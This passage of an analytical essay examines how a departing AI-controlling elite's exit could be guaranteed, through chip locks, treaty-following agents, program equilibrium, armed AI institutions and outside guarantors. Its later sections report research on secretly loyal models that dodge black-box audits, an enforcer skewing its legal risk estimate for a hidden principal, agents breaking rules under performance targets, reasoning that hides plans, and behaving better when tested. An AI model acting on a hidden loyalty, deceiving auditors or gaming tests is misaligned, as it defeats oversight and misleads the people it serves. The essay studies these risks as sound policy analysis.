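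The settlement would therefore have to require locks on new chips as well. If chips stay useful for about three to four years, a forty-year guarantee would depend on the government buying locked replacements ten or more times. This would be easier if manufacturers sold only locked chips, and so few companies make advanced chips that governments might be able to insist on it. Ansari warns that the industry may not stay this concentrated for much longer than it takes to develop the locks.

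### Undeclared chips

The new government also needs to know that the elite hasn't hidden any chips. No inspection can prove this completely. If delivery records show a million chips and inspectors find 985,000, the other 15,000 may have burned out or may be running in a warehouse.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Hidden chips needn't be in one large building, because many small sites can increasingly work together on one training run. Ansari notes that infrared cameras can detect the heat from an undeclared site. But power use alone can't distinguish AI from work such as climate modelling, and nobody has published how often power measurements would raise false alarms.

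Reliable records of AI chips have to start before anyone has a reason to falsify them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes Plan A, under which chip factories and their customers would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. An AI-controlling elite inside the government might run that register itself, so an outside body would need its own copy from early on.

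A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the plan's estimate of how much computing power a determined state could hide. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, the median estimate is that it could acquire about 0.5% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, with an 80% confidence interval of 0.1% to 1.4%. The same comment thread puts the median at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, before allowing for the chance of detection. A company would probably find it harder than a state to hide that many, although one that managed its own data centres could alter its records and report working chips as scrapped.

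A former elite with half a percent of the world's compute could not keep up with everyone else, but it could still have enough to run copies of an existing model, since running a model takes far less computation than training one. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, assuming the world has deliberately slowed its research. The danger also grows as methods improve. If ordinary university equipment could one day train a dangerous system, tracking large stocks of chips would no longer provide much assurance.

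If every advanced chip had expiring firmware that needed a new signature every three months, a hidden chip would stop working unless its owner revealed it by asking for a renewal. The elite would then no longer have to prove that it had kept no hidden chips. This would not catch chips made before the locks existed, but those would gradually become obsolete, so an exit would be much easier to verify several years after locked chips had become standard. *Article VII* of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It has a cruder rule for declared chips that inspectors can't monitor well enough, which is to switch them off and keep checking that they stay off.

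The settlement can also give the elite a reason not to hide chips. Suppose an honest exit is worth 80 to an elite that fully trusts the guarantee, and a secret reserve of chips adds 20 if nobody finds it. If the reserve is discovered, the elite forfeits the guarantee and is left with 10. With a chance of discovery d, hiding chips is worth 100 − 90d on average, so the elite does better to declare everything once d exceeds 20/90, or about 22%.

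If the elite thinks the guarantee has only a 50% chance of holding, an honest exit is worth 45 and hiding chips is worth 65 − 55d, where d is the chance that inspectors find them. That chance must then be at least about 36% for honesty to be the better choice. A more reliable guarantee makes an honest declaration easier to obtain. Scher and Thiergart recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which could raise the chance of discovery considerably, because moving thousands of chips takes drivers, electricians and accountants who might later talk.

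Hidden copies of models are harder to rule out. Under the flexHEG design, a chip could encrypt a model so that only certain other chips could decrypt it, but this protects only models that have never existed outside such hardware. An elite that trained its models on ordinary machines could have copied them years before the exit. Counting chips also would not reveal whether a model handed over by the elite had a hidden loyalty to it.

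## AI systems as enforcers of a settlement

Chip locks still depend on people to recognise a breach and withhold their keys. An AI system might instead read the settlement, recognise a breach and act on it. In the mildest proposal, the government's own AI agents would refuse to carry out a breach. A stronger one relies on programs that read each other's code before they act. In the most ambitious version, an AI institution would control weapons and defend the settlement by itself. Lawyers and theorists developed these ideas for domestic law, treaties and rival AI systems, so they apply to a departing elite only by analogy.

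### Agents that refuse orders

An AI agent is a system that takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries out the task by itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law. They want obedience to law in general, rather than to a programmed list of statutes, to be one of an agent's basic drives, especially in agents that do the work of officials. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that agents obey the law, including when someone orders them to break it, before giving them any public power.

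A law-following agent would protect an elite only while the law did. If a new parliament repealed an amnesty and the constitution allowed the repeal, the prosecutors' agents would help prepare the trial. An exit guarantee therefore needs a legal text that the new government can't amend alone.

*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, comes closer to this. It describes AI agents that carry out their instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. The article is about agreements between states, but a country could put the terms of an elite's exit into a treaty with a foreign guarantor.

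A minister might tell such an agent to transfer a former leader's shares to the state. In the simplest design, the agent writes out its reasoning before it acts. It looks for treaty clauses that the order might breach and works through the plausible readings of each. If the text is unclear, it consults related law or the rulings of a tribunal named in the treaty. It then estimates how likely the transfer is to breach the treaty. If the risk is higher than the treaty allows, the agent refuses and looks for another course of action.

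Negotiators could write far more detailed treaties for AI enforcers, which can search very long documents quickly. A treaty could contain separate rules for a single data centre, or close loopholes that lawyers had found in advance. But longer texts take longer to negotiate and can introduce contradictions.

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could use these agents to make "(potentially) nearly irrevocable" commitments. Its examples are promises to share the benefits of AI with other countries or to protect investors. The second is fairly close to letting an elite keep its wealth. The qualifier "potentially" matters because the article considers today's agents probably too brittle for this use and leaves open how one state would check that another's agents still follow the treaty. Law-following AI is still mainly a research programme. In May 2026, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues called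 it a "plausibly desirable" form of the technology in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

An agent that refuses to take part in a breach can make the breach more expensive, even though it doesn't punish anyone. If the government has to hire people to do the work at a cost of 20, it gains 10 from the breach instead of 30. With a 0.75 chance of punishment, the penalty needed to deter the breach falls from 40 to about 13. This only works for breaches that need a lot of labour, which an arrest doesn't, since a few police officers can make one. It also fails if the government has a second set of agents that were never bound by the treaty, because they could do the work at almost no cost.

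The government might also split a breach into tasks that look harmless separately. One agent lists the shareholders, a second drafts a regulation and a third updates the share register, and each concludes that its own task is lawful. *Treaty-Following AI* identifies this as an unsolved problem for groups of agents.

Agents that aren't designed to follow the treaty might breach it without being asked if they judged that this would help the government, and the former elite couldn't easily tell whether a minister had ordered the breach. The article's remedy is for the treaty to make the state responsible for whatever its agents do. The original law-following proposal instead gives the agents legal duties of their own without the full rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies this as the proposal's central innovation. A former elite would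 probably prefer to hold the state responsible, since an agent has no property to forfeit.

### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each side hands its decision to a program. Each program receives the other's source code before it chooses, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the underlying idea of a conditional commitment to Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining.

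The table applies the idea to an exit. The elite decides whether to hand over everything or hide some chips, and the government decides whether to keep its promise. Each pair lists the elite's payoff first and the government's second. The top row comes from the original worked example, and the bottom row is invented.

| | Government keeps its promise | Government breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
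| Elite hands over everything | 80, 70 | 10, 85 |
| Elite hides some chips | 100, 30 | 30, 40 |

The government and the elite face a prisoner's dilemma. The government does better by breaking its promise whatever the elite does, getting 85 instead of 70 if the elite is honest and 40 instead of 30 if the elite hides chips. The elite also does better by hiding chips whatever the government does. Both therefore cheat, which leaves the elite with 30 and the government with 40, although they would have got 80 and 70 if both had been honest.

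Suppose each side now submits a program. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives a very simple one, which it credits to McAfee, that cooperates if the other program's code is the same as its own and otherwise defects. If both sides submit it, both cooperate. If the government submits anything else, the elite's program hides chips and the government gets at most 40 instead of 70. If the elite submits anything else, the government's program breaks the promise and the elite gets at most 30 instead of 80. Neither side gains by switching, even though they meet only once and no court is involved.

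Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, which here is 30 for the elite and 40 for the government. These outcomes include both very generous and very meager guarantees, so the two sides would still have to bargain over the terms.

McAfee's program is fragile because it requires the two sides' code to match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs would defect against each other if one were written in the programming language C++ and the other in Python. A routine security fix to one side's program could also end the settlement. The paper constructs programs that use mathematical proofs to reason about each other's behaviour, so they can cooperate even when their code differs, if both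 follow a certain principle of fairness.

Simulation is more practical. Each program runs a copy of the other to see what it would do, and responds in kind. But that copy would run a further copy of the first program, and so on without end. To prevent this, each program can cooperate without running the simulation in a small share of cases. If that share is 5%, the chain stops after 20 levels on average. Cooper and colleagues note that an earlier version of this method does not generally work with three or more players, and an exit with two guarantors has four players. Their own programs work with more players but need a shared source of random numbers to support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

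A modern AI model is much harder to read than these short programs. Leskelä points out that nobody could predict what a salamander will do next from a snapshot of the connections in its brain. Even a system that had made itself easy to inspect might already have made arrangements elsewhere, as an elite might by leaving instructions with an ally abroad. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner in which language-model agents that could read each other's programs behaved both cooperatively and deceptively.

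Leskelä suggests that AI systems too opaque to read each other could jointly build a much more capable one to judge whether each of them intends to keep its promises. Building it together would make it harder for either side to bias the result. This arbitrator would only verify promises and would leave punishment to others. But it would need much more computing power than the systems it examined, and would have to keep growing as they improved.

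A bigger obstacle for an exit guarantee is that the programs' choices have to be final. A parliament can vote the following year to break the promise, whatever program an earlier government submitted. Like smart contracts, these programs therefore suit only exchanges that they fully control, such as releasing a model's files in return for money.

### An institution with its own weapons

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human) could run an institution that pursued a fixed set of goals for millions of years. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and gave it the means to defend itself, nobody on Earth could stop it.

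Human institutions change partly because their staff die and their successors want different things. An AI institution could store its original values in many places and use error correction to keep the copies exact. When a new kind of question arose, it could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it what had happened since, and ask for its judgment. It could also ask many copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority. If each of nine copies had an independent 10% chance of drifting to the wrong answer, the majority would be wrong only about 0.09% of the time. But voting would not correct a flaw that all the copies share, such as a mistake in the original design.

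Forethought claims that this is feasible but does not predict that anyone will do it. The argument also depends on engineers eventually learning to give AI systems the goals they intend, which they can't yet do reliably.

Rivals might also hand over their weapons willingly, though this argument is more speculative. States keep armies partly because their promises to each other, like exit guarantees, are time-inconsistent. If both sides could trust an AI system to hold the weapons under agreed rules, they could save the cost of an arms race and avoid a war. They would only need to trust it enough to prefer the deal to the alternatives. But a state that expected to fall behind soon might attack before anyone had built a system worth trusting.

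An elite could use the same arrangement by giving its armed AI systems to the institution instead of the new government. The institution would then stop the government from jailing the elite and stop the elite from returning to power. This would solve the problem of retained power, because the elite could disarm without losing its protection.

This arrangement would have serious drawbacks. To stay in control, the institution would have to prevent anyone else from building weapons or AI systems that could match it. Forethought expects that this would require surveillance of other people, so keeping a promise to a few dozen former rulers might mean monitoring everyone. The terms would also reflect each side's strength when they made the bargain, so an elite that was strong then would retain favorable terms even if it soon lost its advantage. Finally, a single country's institution would lack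 the worldwide dominance that the argument assumes, so a foreign power might still overrule it.

### A tax on large AI holdings

Suppose the settlement forbids the state to "seize" the property that the former elite keeps. Fifteen years later, parliament passes a tax of 8% a year on all AI holdings above a high threshold. The law doesn't mention the former elite, but they own 60% of the holdings it taxes. If those holdings earn 10% a year, they still grow by about 1% a year after the tax. If they earn 3%, they shrink by about 42% in ten years.

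A treaty-following agent in the tax office now has to decide whether to collect. By default it would apply the rules of interpretation in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which *Treaty-Following AI* examines one by one. It would start with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context. A tax isn't usually a seizure, and this one applies to everybody above the threshold. But the agent must also consider the treaty's object and purpose. The purpose was to let the elite keep its wealth, and the treaty would achieve little if that wealth could simply be taxed away.

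The agent would next look at how the two sides had applied the treaty. If the elite had paid smaller taxes for fifteen years without complaint, that would favour the government. If the meaning was still unclear, the agent could check records of the negotiations. They might show that the elite asked for a tax exemption and the other side refused, or they might not mention tax at all, perhaps because everyone assumed that the word "seize" covered it.

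Each side could try to influence the records that the agent consults. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a network of pro-Russian websites that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence what AI models learn. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. A government could similarly flood the internet with claims that its reading of the treaty had always been the accepted one. The agent could guard against this by using only certified records, but this would require someone to certify them.

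Suppose the agent estimates a 30% chance of a breach. If the treaty tells agents to refuse whenever the risk is above 10%, the agent won't collect the tax. If the limit is 40%, it will. The outcome depends on the limit, even though the negotiators who chose it may never have thought about taxes. A lower limit protects the elite better but blocks more lawful policies.

The former elite's own agents might read the same clause differently. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that governments are unlikely to want agents that ignore their interests when several readings are legally defensible. Two honest agents could therefore disagree the way opposing lawyers do.

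A tribunal could resolve the disagreement. The article proposes naming one in the treaty and having it rule on hypothetical cases as well as real ones, so that agents have precedents to follow. The two sides could ask it to rule on a hypothetical wealth tax before the elite leaves, when both still have a reason to compromise. This is probably the most useful suggestion for an exit, although no tribunal could foresee every law that a parliament might pass over forty years. Tribunals can also drift from what the parties intended. If the new government could choose the judges, the agents would enforce that government's interpretation.

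Programs that read each other's code would need a precise rule in advance, such as a ceiling of 2% a year on any tax. That rule is easy to check, but parliament could get around it by charging AI companies more for electricity or licences. The rule would also forbid a higher tax in an unforeseen war or depression.

An armed institution would also have to interpret the clause, and it could then stop the state from collecting the tax. It might consult fresh copies of its original system, which would contain a record of what the negotiators meant but no information about the economy that led parliament to act. If it sided with the elite, it would be using force against an elected parliament over the meaning of one word.

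### Who can retrain the enforcer

A new government that dislikes the agents' answer may try to retrain them until they accept the tax, or replace them with models that have never seen the settlement. If retraining costs the government 5 and the breach gains it 30, it comes out 25 ahead. Agents that the government can retrain at will therefore can't guarantee the settlement, even if they follow its text perfectly until they are retrained.

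Making the enforcer impossible to retrain also makes it impossible to repair. If it had a 2% chance each year of wrongly blocking something important, such as emergency use of a data centre during an epidemic, the chance of at least one such mistake over forty years would be about 55%. It would also be outside democratic control, since voters could change the government but not the system that limited what a government could do. The former elite could be harmed too, because the enforcer might wrongly classify a real seizure as lawful. Both sides would therefore want a way to correct mistakes, but each would fear that the other would use it to change the terms.

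Even an enforcer that nobody may retrain will eventually need replacing, because AI companies often release new models and an old one may be unable to supervise or resist them. If a new model takes over every year, and each handover has a 99% chance of preserving the settlement, the settlement has a 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, chance of surviving forty handovers. That is below the 71% the elite needed in the original example.

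*Treaty-Following AI* considers having current agents ensure that their successors also follow the treaty. These agents would need wide access to the networks and people that develop new models. Governments might well refuse that access, and a flawed agent would be well placed to pass on its flaw. The article also suggests comparing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with those of an approved version. Another option is to send agents random legal questions and compare their answers with those of a certified model. These checks would reveal unauthorised changes, but the parties would still have to decide which changes to authorise.

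Hardware locks could require several key holders to approve any retraining, but the parties would then dispute who holds the keys. It may also help to separate the power to stop an enforcer from the power to rewrite it. If an AI agent protects property only by refusing to help seize it, switching it off does not by itself take anyone's property. Voters could therefore safely keep an off switch if the government had no other agents to carry out the seizure. Switching off an armed institution, however, would immediately remove the elite's protection.

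The choice of whom an AI enforcer should obey is hardest when the rules are vague. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) raises the question of what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. Such a crisis could easily arise in the years after an exit if, for example, a court set up under the old rulers declared a law void and the new parliament insisted that it was valid. An enforcer that obeyed the court would do the opposite of one that obeyed parliament, and either could claim to be following the law.

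### Obedience to the builder

The new government would also have to ask who built the enforcer. An elite that controlled the most powerful AI would have the best engineers and models for the job, and might be the only group able to do it. That elite could secretly make the enforcer obey them.

Forethought calls this a secret loyalty: the system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. In its account, the danger grows once AI systems do most AI development. A chief executive could tell them to give the next generation a hidden loyalty, which that generation could pass to its successors without any human engineer knowing. Eventually the loyal systems might run government departments or weapons. Auditors could miss the loyalty because their own AI was weaker, or because the company hadn't let them see enough of the model and its training data.

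In April 2025, when the report appeared, researchers could already train models to hide their aims. Forethought considered that deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to plant a loyalty in a prominent system without anyone noticing. It also expected detection methods to improve, so whoever plants a loyalty may not keep the advantage.

A secretly loyal enforcer could help the former elite without staging a coup. It could raise its estimate of the risk that the wealth tax is a breach from 30% to 45% and give respectable legal reasons for doing so. If the limit for acting is a 40% risk, it would then refuse to collect a tax that an honest agent would have collected. The new government would find it very hard to prove disloyalty from a single disputed clause.

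Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well auditors can find secret loyalties. They trained three sizes of a small open model to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and to behave normally otherwise. Audits that examined only the models' behaviour rarely detected the loyalty. Knowing whom the model served helped the auditors, but detection rates stayed low. Checking the training data worked better, but became less precise as the suspicious examples became rarer.

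After an exit, the auditors would at least know whom to suspect. But a clean result might still mean little. If the government starts with a 20% suspicion that the elite has planted a loyalty, and an audit would find 30% of such loyalties and never raise a false alarm, then after a clean audit the suspicion should be

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%.

An audit that found 95% of loyalties would reduce it to about 1%.

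The settlement should therefore give auditors the training data and code as well as the finished model. Forethought recommends inspecting all of these and buying military AI from several suppliers. But a departing elite could hand over false training records. It would be safer for engineers from both sides to train a new enforcer together, using data that both had checked and without using the elite's models to write the code. This enforcer might be less capable than the elite's best system, but it may not need to be the most capable if it mainly reads a treaty and refuses orders.

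A new government that hosted or updated the enforcer could also secretly make it loyal to the cabinet, and the elite might not find out until the AI agents helped arrest its members.

### How reliable current agents are

Recent tests give little reason to trust AI agents to keep a promise for decades. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested agents on 40 realistic computer tasks where breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule would help them meet a performance target. The violation rate ranged from 0.0% to 62.8% across 12 current models and 9 earlier ones. Models often judged afterwards that their own actions had been unethical, so they had apparently recognised the rule and broken it anyway. A tax office that rewarded its AI agents for revenue could create the same pressure.

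Those models were current in late 2025, and newer ones may do better. But results on the benchmark did not improve steadily from one generation to the next, so a new government couldn't assume that an updated enforcer would be as reliable as the one it replaced.

Agents may also break the law when nobody is pressing them to. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gave agents ordinary, harmless requests and checked whether their actions complied with European Union law. It found that current training does not make agents follow the law reliably enough to be trustworthy. It tested only single steps, so it provides little evidence about how agents behave over a long task.

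Even a perfect score in tests like these would be weak evidence. A system that passes 40 independent trials could plausibly still fail about 7% of the time. *Treaty-Following AI* describes hypothetical agents that each make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. An agent that makes one serious mistake per million decisions would have a 9.5% chance of making at least one in a year of 100,000 decisions. Many mistakes would be reversible, but a wrongful arrest or a leaked model might not be.

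Legal skill is improving faster than reliability. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading international law competition. The scores ranged from average to superior, and a few were nearly perfect, although the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and style. In another experiment, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models to identify rules of customary international law. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers, but further questions showed that they had not used the method.

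The written reasoning of a treaty-following agent might be similarly misleading, because the agent could decide for some other reason and then produce an argument to fit. Training can make this worse, since models penalised for stating plans to misbehave sometimes learn to leave those plans out of their written reasoning. Some agents also behave better when they recognise a test. The parties might settle for agents that reached acceptable conclusions in thousands of trial cases, whatever their actual reasoning, but the trials would have to resemble later disputes.

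*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends letting independent bodies examine AI companies' tests of whether their systems follow the law, and run their own. It also recommends comparing agents with people who do the same work, and studying agents in real use as well as in experiments. Such studies could start long before any exit, in ministries that already use AI for routine decisions.

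Human reviewers may not be able to keep up with much more capable agents. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) discusses having AI agents check one another's compliance with the law, but warns that this is not trivial and carries risks. If the elite built both the agent and its checker, the two systems might share a hidden loyalty, and even honest systems with similar training might make the same mistakes. *Treaty-Following AI* therefore favours leaving the final say on what a treaty means to independent human experts. After an exit, these experts would need to work somewhere the new government couldn't dismiss them.

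## Outside guarantors

Experts abroad can rule that a new government has broken an exit guarantee, but their ruling alone doesn't punish that government. A guarantor promises to protect the settlement, so it has to be able and willing to punish a breach. A mediator only helps the two sides reach a deal, and a host only gives the departing ruler somewhere to live.

General Raoul Cédras, who overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991, left power in 1994 under a deal that no outside state guaranteed. The Enough Project's *A Way Out?* (2017), a review of how entrenched rulers have left office, describes how former US president Jimmy Carter negotiated the terms. Cédras would leave the army once parliament approved an amnesty, or by 15 October at the latest. He resigned that month and moved to Panama. The UN Security Council had authorised a multinational force to remove the generals, but no outside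 state undertook to punish a later Haitian government that ignored the amnesty.

### Guarantors in civil wars

The best evidence about guarantors comes from civil wars. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) studied 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. Only 20% ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states. Walter argues that this is because states keep their own armies after a peace treaty, whereas the sides in a civil war have to merge theirs. Once a rebel group has disarmed, it can't enforce the treaty or survive an attack. An elite that has handed over its data centres is in much the same position.

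Enemies in these wars often agreed on terms. Seventeen of the 41 wars had formal peace talks, and 16 of those produced at least a draft ceasefire. But the two sides signed and carried out a settlement in only eight, as Walter reports in *Designing Transitions from Civil War*. Talks always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the two sides' ideology or original aims, and usually failed when none did.

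Disarming in small steps doesn't solve the problem, for much the same reason that handing over data centres one at a time doesn't. Walter adds that people who expect to die if a plan fails may reject it even if it has a 95% chance of being safe.

The guarantor's own promise has to be believable too, and Walter gives three conditions for this. The guarantor needs its own interest in keeping the promise, such as investments or an alliance, and enough force to punish whichever side cheats. It also has to show its resolve, for instance by stationing troops where any attack would draw them in, as Britain did in Zimbabwe. Some rebels have held out for outside protection. In Sudan, the Anya Nya delayed signing the Addis Ababa agreement until Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia personally guaranteed their safety. In Angola, the UNITA rebels refused to start demobilising until 12,000 UN peacekeepers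 were in place.

Walter's finding probably overstates what guarantors achieve, because outside powers may prefer to guarantee deals that already look likely to last. Every guaranteed settlement succeeded, but there were at most eight of them, since only eight settlements succeeded at all. Even if their true success rate were 69%, slightly below the 71% the elite needed in the original example, eight successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time.

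Guarantors may not always be necessary, either. According to *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*, Walter claims that security guarantees are necessary but not sufficient. Yet El Salvador's guerrillas disarmed in 1992 under UN observers and police who could not have defended them by force. In *Committing to Peace*, Walter argues that the sides also need guaranteed shares of power in the first post-war government. An AI-controlling elite that kept such a share would have only partly given up power.

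Walter's guarantors mainly had to get the two sides through disarmament, whereas an exit guarantee may have to last for decades. Soldiers deposed Haile Selassie in 1974, two years after the Addis Ababa agreement. When Sudan's president abolished the South's self-government in 1983, nobody enforced the agreement, and war resumed. Zimbabwe's rival armies got through the 1980 election, but government troops later killed thousands of civilians in the region that supported the losing guerrilla movement, and Britain did not intervene.

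### What hosts gained and what changed

Many rulers have left power with only a host country to protect them. A host can break its promise simply by handing the exile over, so it matters what the host gains by keeping him.

Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, was losing a civil war in 2003, and a UN-backed court in Sierra Leone had indicted him over the war there. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, offered him asylum that July, and Taylor left in August. According to the Enough Project, he received three hilltop villas in Calabar. In return, he could not comment on Liberian affairs, and he needed permission to leave the city or give interviews.

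Nigeria, which had sent thousands of peacekeepers to the region, gained an end to the war, but keeping Taylor brought it little benefit once the fighting had stopped. In March 2006 Liberia's newly elected president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, asked Nigeria to hand him over, and the United States pressed Nigeria to agree. Obasanjo, who had made the promise himself, said Liberia could take him. Taylor fled, and Nigerian police caught him near the border with Cameroon. The court sentenced him to 50 years in prison in 2012.

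Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia lost an election in December 2016 and at first accepted the result, but then changed his mind, probably because he feared that the opposition would prosecute him and seize his property. The West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, threatened to send in troops, and he left for Equatorial Guinea on 21 January 2017. ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN declared that they would work with the new government to protect his rights and his lawful property. But in December 2024, ECOWAS itself approved a special court to try crimes from his time in power.

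Jammeh was then still living in Equatorial Guinea. His host, Teodoro Obiang, had ruled since 1979 and had his own reasons for wanting other countries to leave retired rulers alone. Obiang said in 2018 that protecting Jammeh would reassure other African leaders who had to step down. Unlike Nigeria's benefit from sheltering Taylor, Obiang's benefit from sheltering Jammeh lasts as long as he expects that he or his family might need similar protection.

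Bashar al-Assad made no settlement with his opponents before he flew to Russia in December 2024, as rebels took Damascus. Russia had fought for him since 2015, and sheltering him shows its other allies that it won't abandon them. But Russia also wants to keep its military bases in Syria. Those bases now depend on a government that wants to put Assad on trial. Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, visited Moscow in October 2025, and Russia was still sheltering Assad at the end of that year. If Syria offered to let Russia keep the bases in exchange for Assad, Russia would have a stronger reason to give him up.

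Sheikh Hasina fled to India in August 2024, after a student-led uprising ended her 15 years as prime minister of Bangladesh. In November 2025 a Bangladeshi court sentenced her to death in her absence over a crackdown in which about 1,400 people died. She denies wrongdoing. Bangladesh has asked India to extradite her. According to ETV Bharat's *Sheikh Hasina's Extradition Continues To Pose A Test For India-Bangladesh Ties* (2026), the two countries' treaty doesn't count murder as a political offence but lets either country refuse a request that would be unjust or oppressive. India has neither agreed nor refused. It can still do either, so Hasina has no promise to rely on.

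India has also let her stay active in politics, which Nigeria tried to prevent with Taylor. Republic World's *Bangladesh Seeks Sheikh Hasina's Extradition From India* reports that she spoke at an audio-only press conference in New Delhi in August 2026. When Bangladesh objected angrily, India replied that a private media organisation had arranged the event. In early December, she postponed a planned return from 16 December to the end of the month. Rai's *Sheikh Hasina postpones Bangladesh return, vows to return by year-end* reports that she blamed a lack of flights, but Bangladesh had also refused her a new passport. Bangladeshi police arrested 11,772 members and leaders of her party in November. India was still examining the extradition request.

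### Fewer safe places abroad

Foreign courts have made exile riskier since 1998, when Pinochet was arrested and the treaty creating the International Criminal Court was adopted. Some national courts use universal jurisdiction, which lets them try foreigners for grave crimes committed in other countries. Kim (2026), in *Crumbling Safe Havens?*, argues that these changes have made rebel leaders more willing to go home under an amnesty. For example, Mahamat Nouri led a Chadian rebel group from France until French authorities arrested him in 2019. He then sought legal guarantees from Chad's government and returned under an amnesty after a peace deal in 2022.

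Kim's data cover civil conflicts between 1946 and 2014. For rebel groups with bases abroad, the estimated chance of getting an amnesty for serious crimes rose from about 9% in conflicts that ended before 1998 to 28% in later ones. For groups without foreign bases, the chance fell from 18% to 6%. For groups with foreign bases, the estimated chance in a given year also rises from about 1% when the ICC is not involved in the host country to more than 20% when it is most involved.

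Other things changed after 1998 too, and governments that grant more amnesties may not honor them for longer. Kim does find that rebel leaders who returned under an amnesty generally escaped later punishment. But an AI-controlling elite that ran a government would resemble heads of state more than rebels. Kim (2024) notes in *The Narrowing Path* that state leaders implicated in mass atrocities increasingly struggle to find exile. If they also doubt that an amnesty at home would last, they may hold on to power. Such an amnesty protects them only while they stay in the country and its government refuses to hand them over. An elite that had committed no atrocities would have much less to fear from these courts.

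A state that offers safe passage may also be unable to promise what the ruler wants. According to press reports in late 2025 that cited unnamed officials, Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela had offered to leave if the United States gave him a full amnesty and the ICC dropped its case. US forces captured him in January 2026. If the reports were accurate, the United States could not have met his terms alone, because it doesn't control the ICC.

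### Protecting an AI-controlling elite

A guarantor for an AI-controlling elite would have to remain strong enough to punish a government that had inherited the elite's AI systems. Suppose the guarantor could inflict a loss of 80 on the day of the exit, but the loss it could inflict fell by a fifth every year as the country became more powerful. With the same 0.75 chance of punishment as before, deterring a breach that gains 30 requires a loss of 40. The guarantor could inflict about 41 after three years but only 33 after four, so it could deter a breach for little more than three years. A state that supplied chips the country couldn't replace might remain able to punish a breach for longer than one with a large army.

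The guarantor would probably want something in return, and an elite's most valuable possessions may be its models and its knowledge of how to build them. If the elite handed over a copy of its best model at the start, the guarantor would soon have no more reason to protect the elite than Nigeria had to protect Charles Taylor. The copy would also give another state much of the power the elite was supposed to give up.

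If the elite advised the guarantor for many years in exchange for protection, the guarantor would have more reason to keep its promise, but the advice would lose value as AI improved. Suppose the advice is worth 10 to the guarantor in the first year and half as much each year after that. At the start, all the future advice is worth 20, but after three years the remainder is worth only 2.5. The new government could then offer the guarantor 5 to abandon the elite, and the guarantor would gain by accepting. A yearly fee that kept pace with the economy would hold its value better.

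Guarantors may also use the role to interfere. Walter cites Syria in Lebanon as a guarantor with enough troops there to deter a breach. Syrian troops stayed until 2005, about 15 years after the civil war ended, and Syria dominated Lebanese politics for much of that time. A guarantor of an AI settlement might demand access to data centres or government records on the pretext of checking that the elite was safe. A fixed list of breaches and an independent panel, like those in the escrow contract, would limit this.

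### Who binds the guarantor

The strongest guarantor might be another state with powerful AI. But that state might also be able to seize the elite's models or dominate the whole country, so both sides would need a reason to trust it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper doesn't discuss elite exits, but a guarantor would also have to make promises about power it might only gain later.

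Patell and Guest describe two difficulties. A penalty, like a bond held in escrow, can become too small to deter a state that AI has made much richer and stronger. The state's aims can also change, because new leaders take office or because overwhelming power tempts the existing ones.

Their model shows why some costly gestures don't help. Let V be what an aggressive state would gain by exploiting its power, and m be a cost. If the state pays m only when it breaks its promise, breaking it is worth V − m and keeping it is worth 0. It therefore keeps the promise if

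m ≥ V.

Suppose a state would gain V by breaking a promise. If it pays m in advance, whether or not it later keeps the promise, then breaking it is worth V − m and keeping it is worth −m. The state still gains V by breaking the promise, however large m is. An aggressive state might gladly pay in advance to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. By analogy, a guarantor's heavy spending on the elite's new home would not show that it would keep protecting them.

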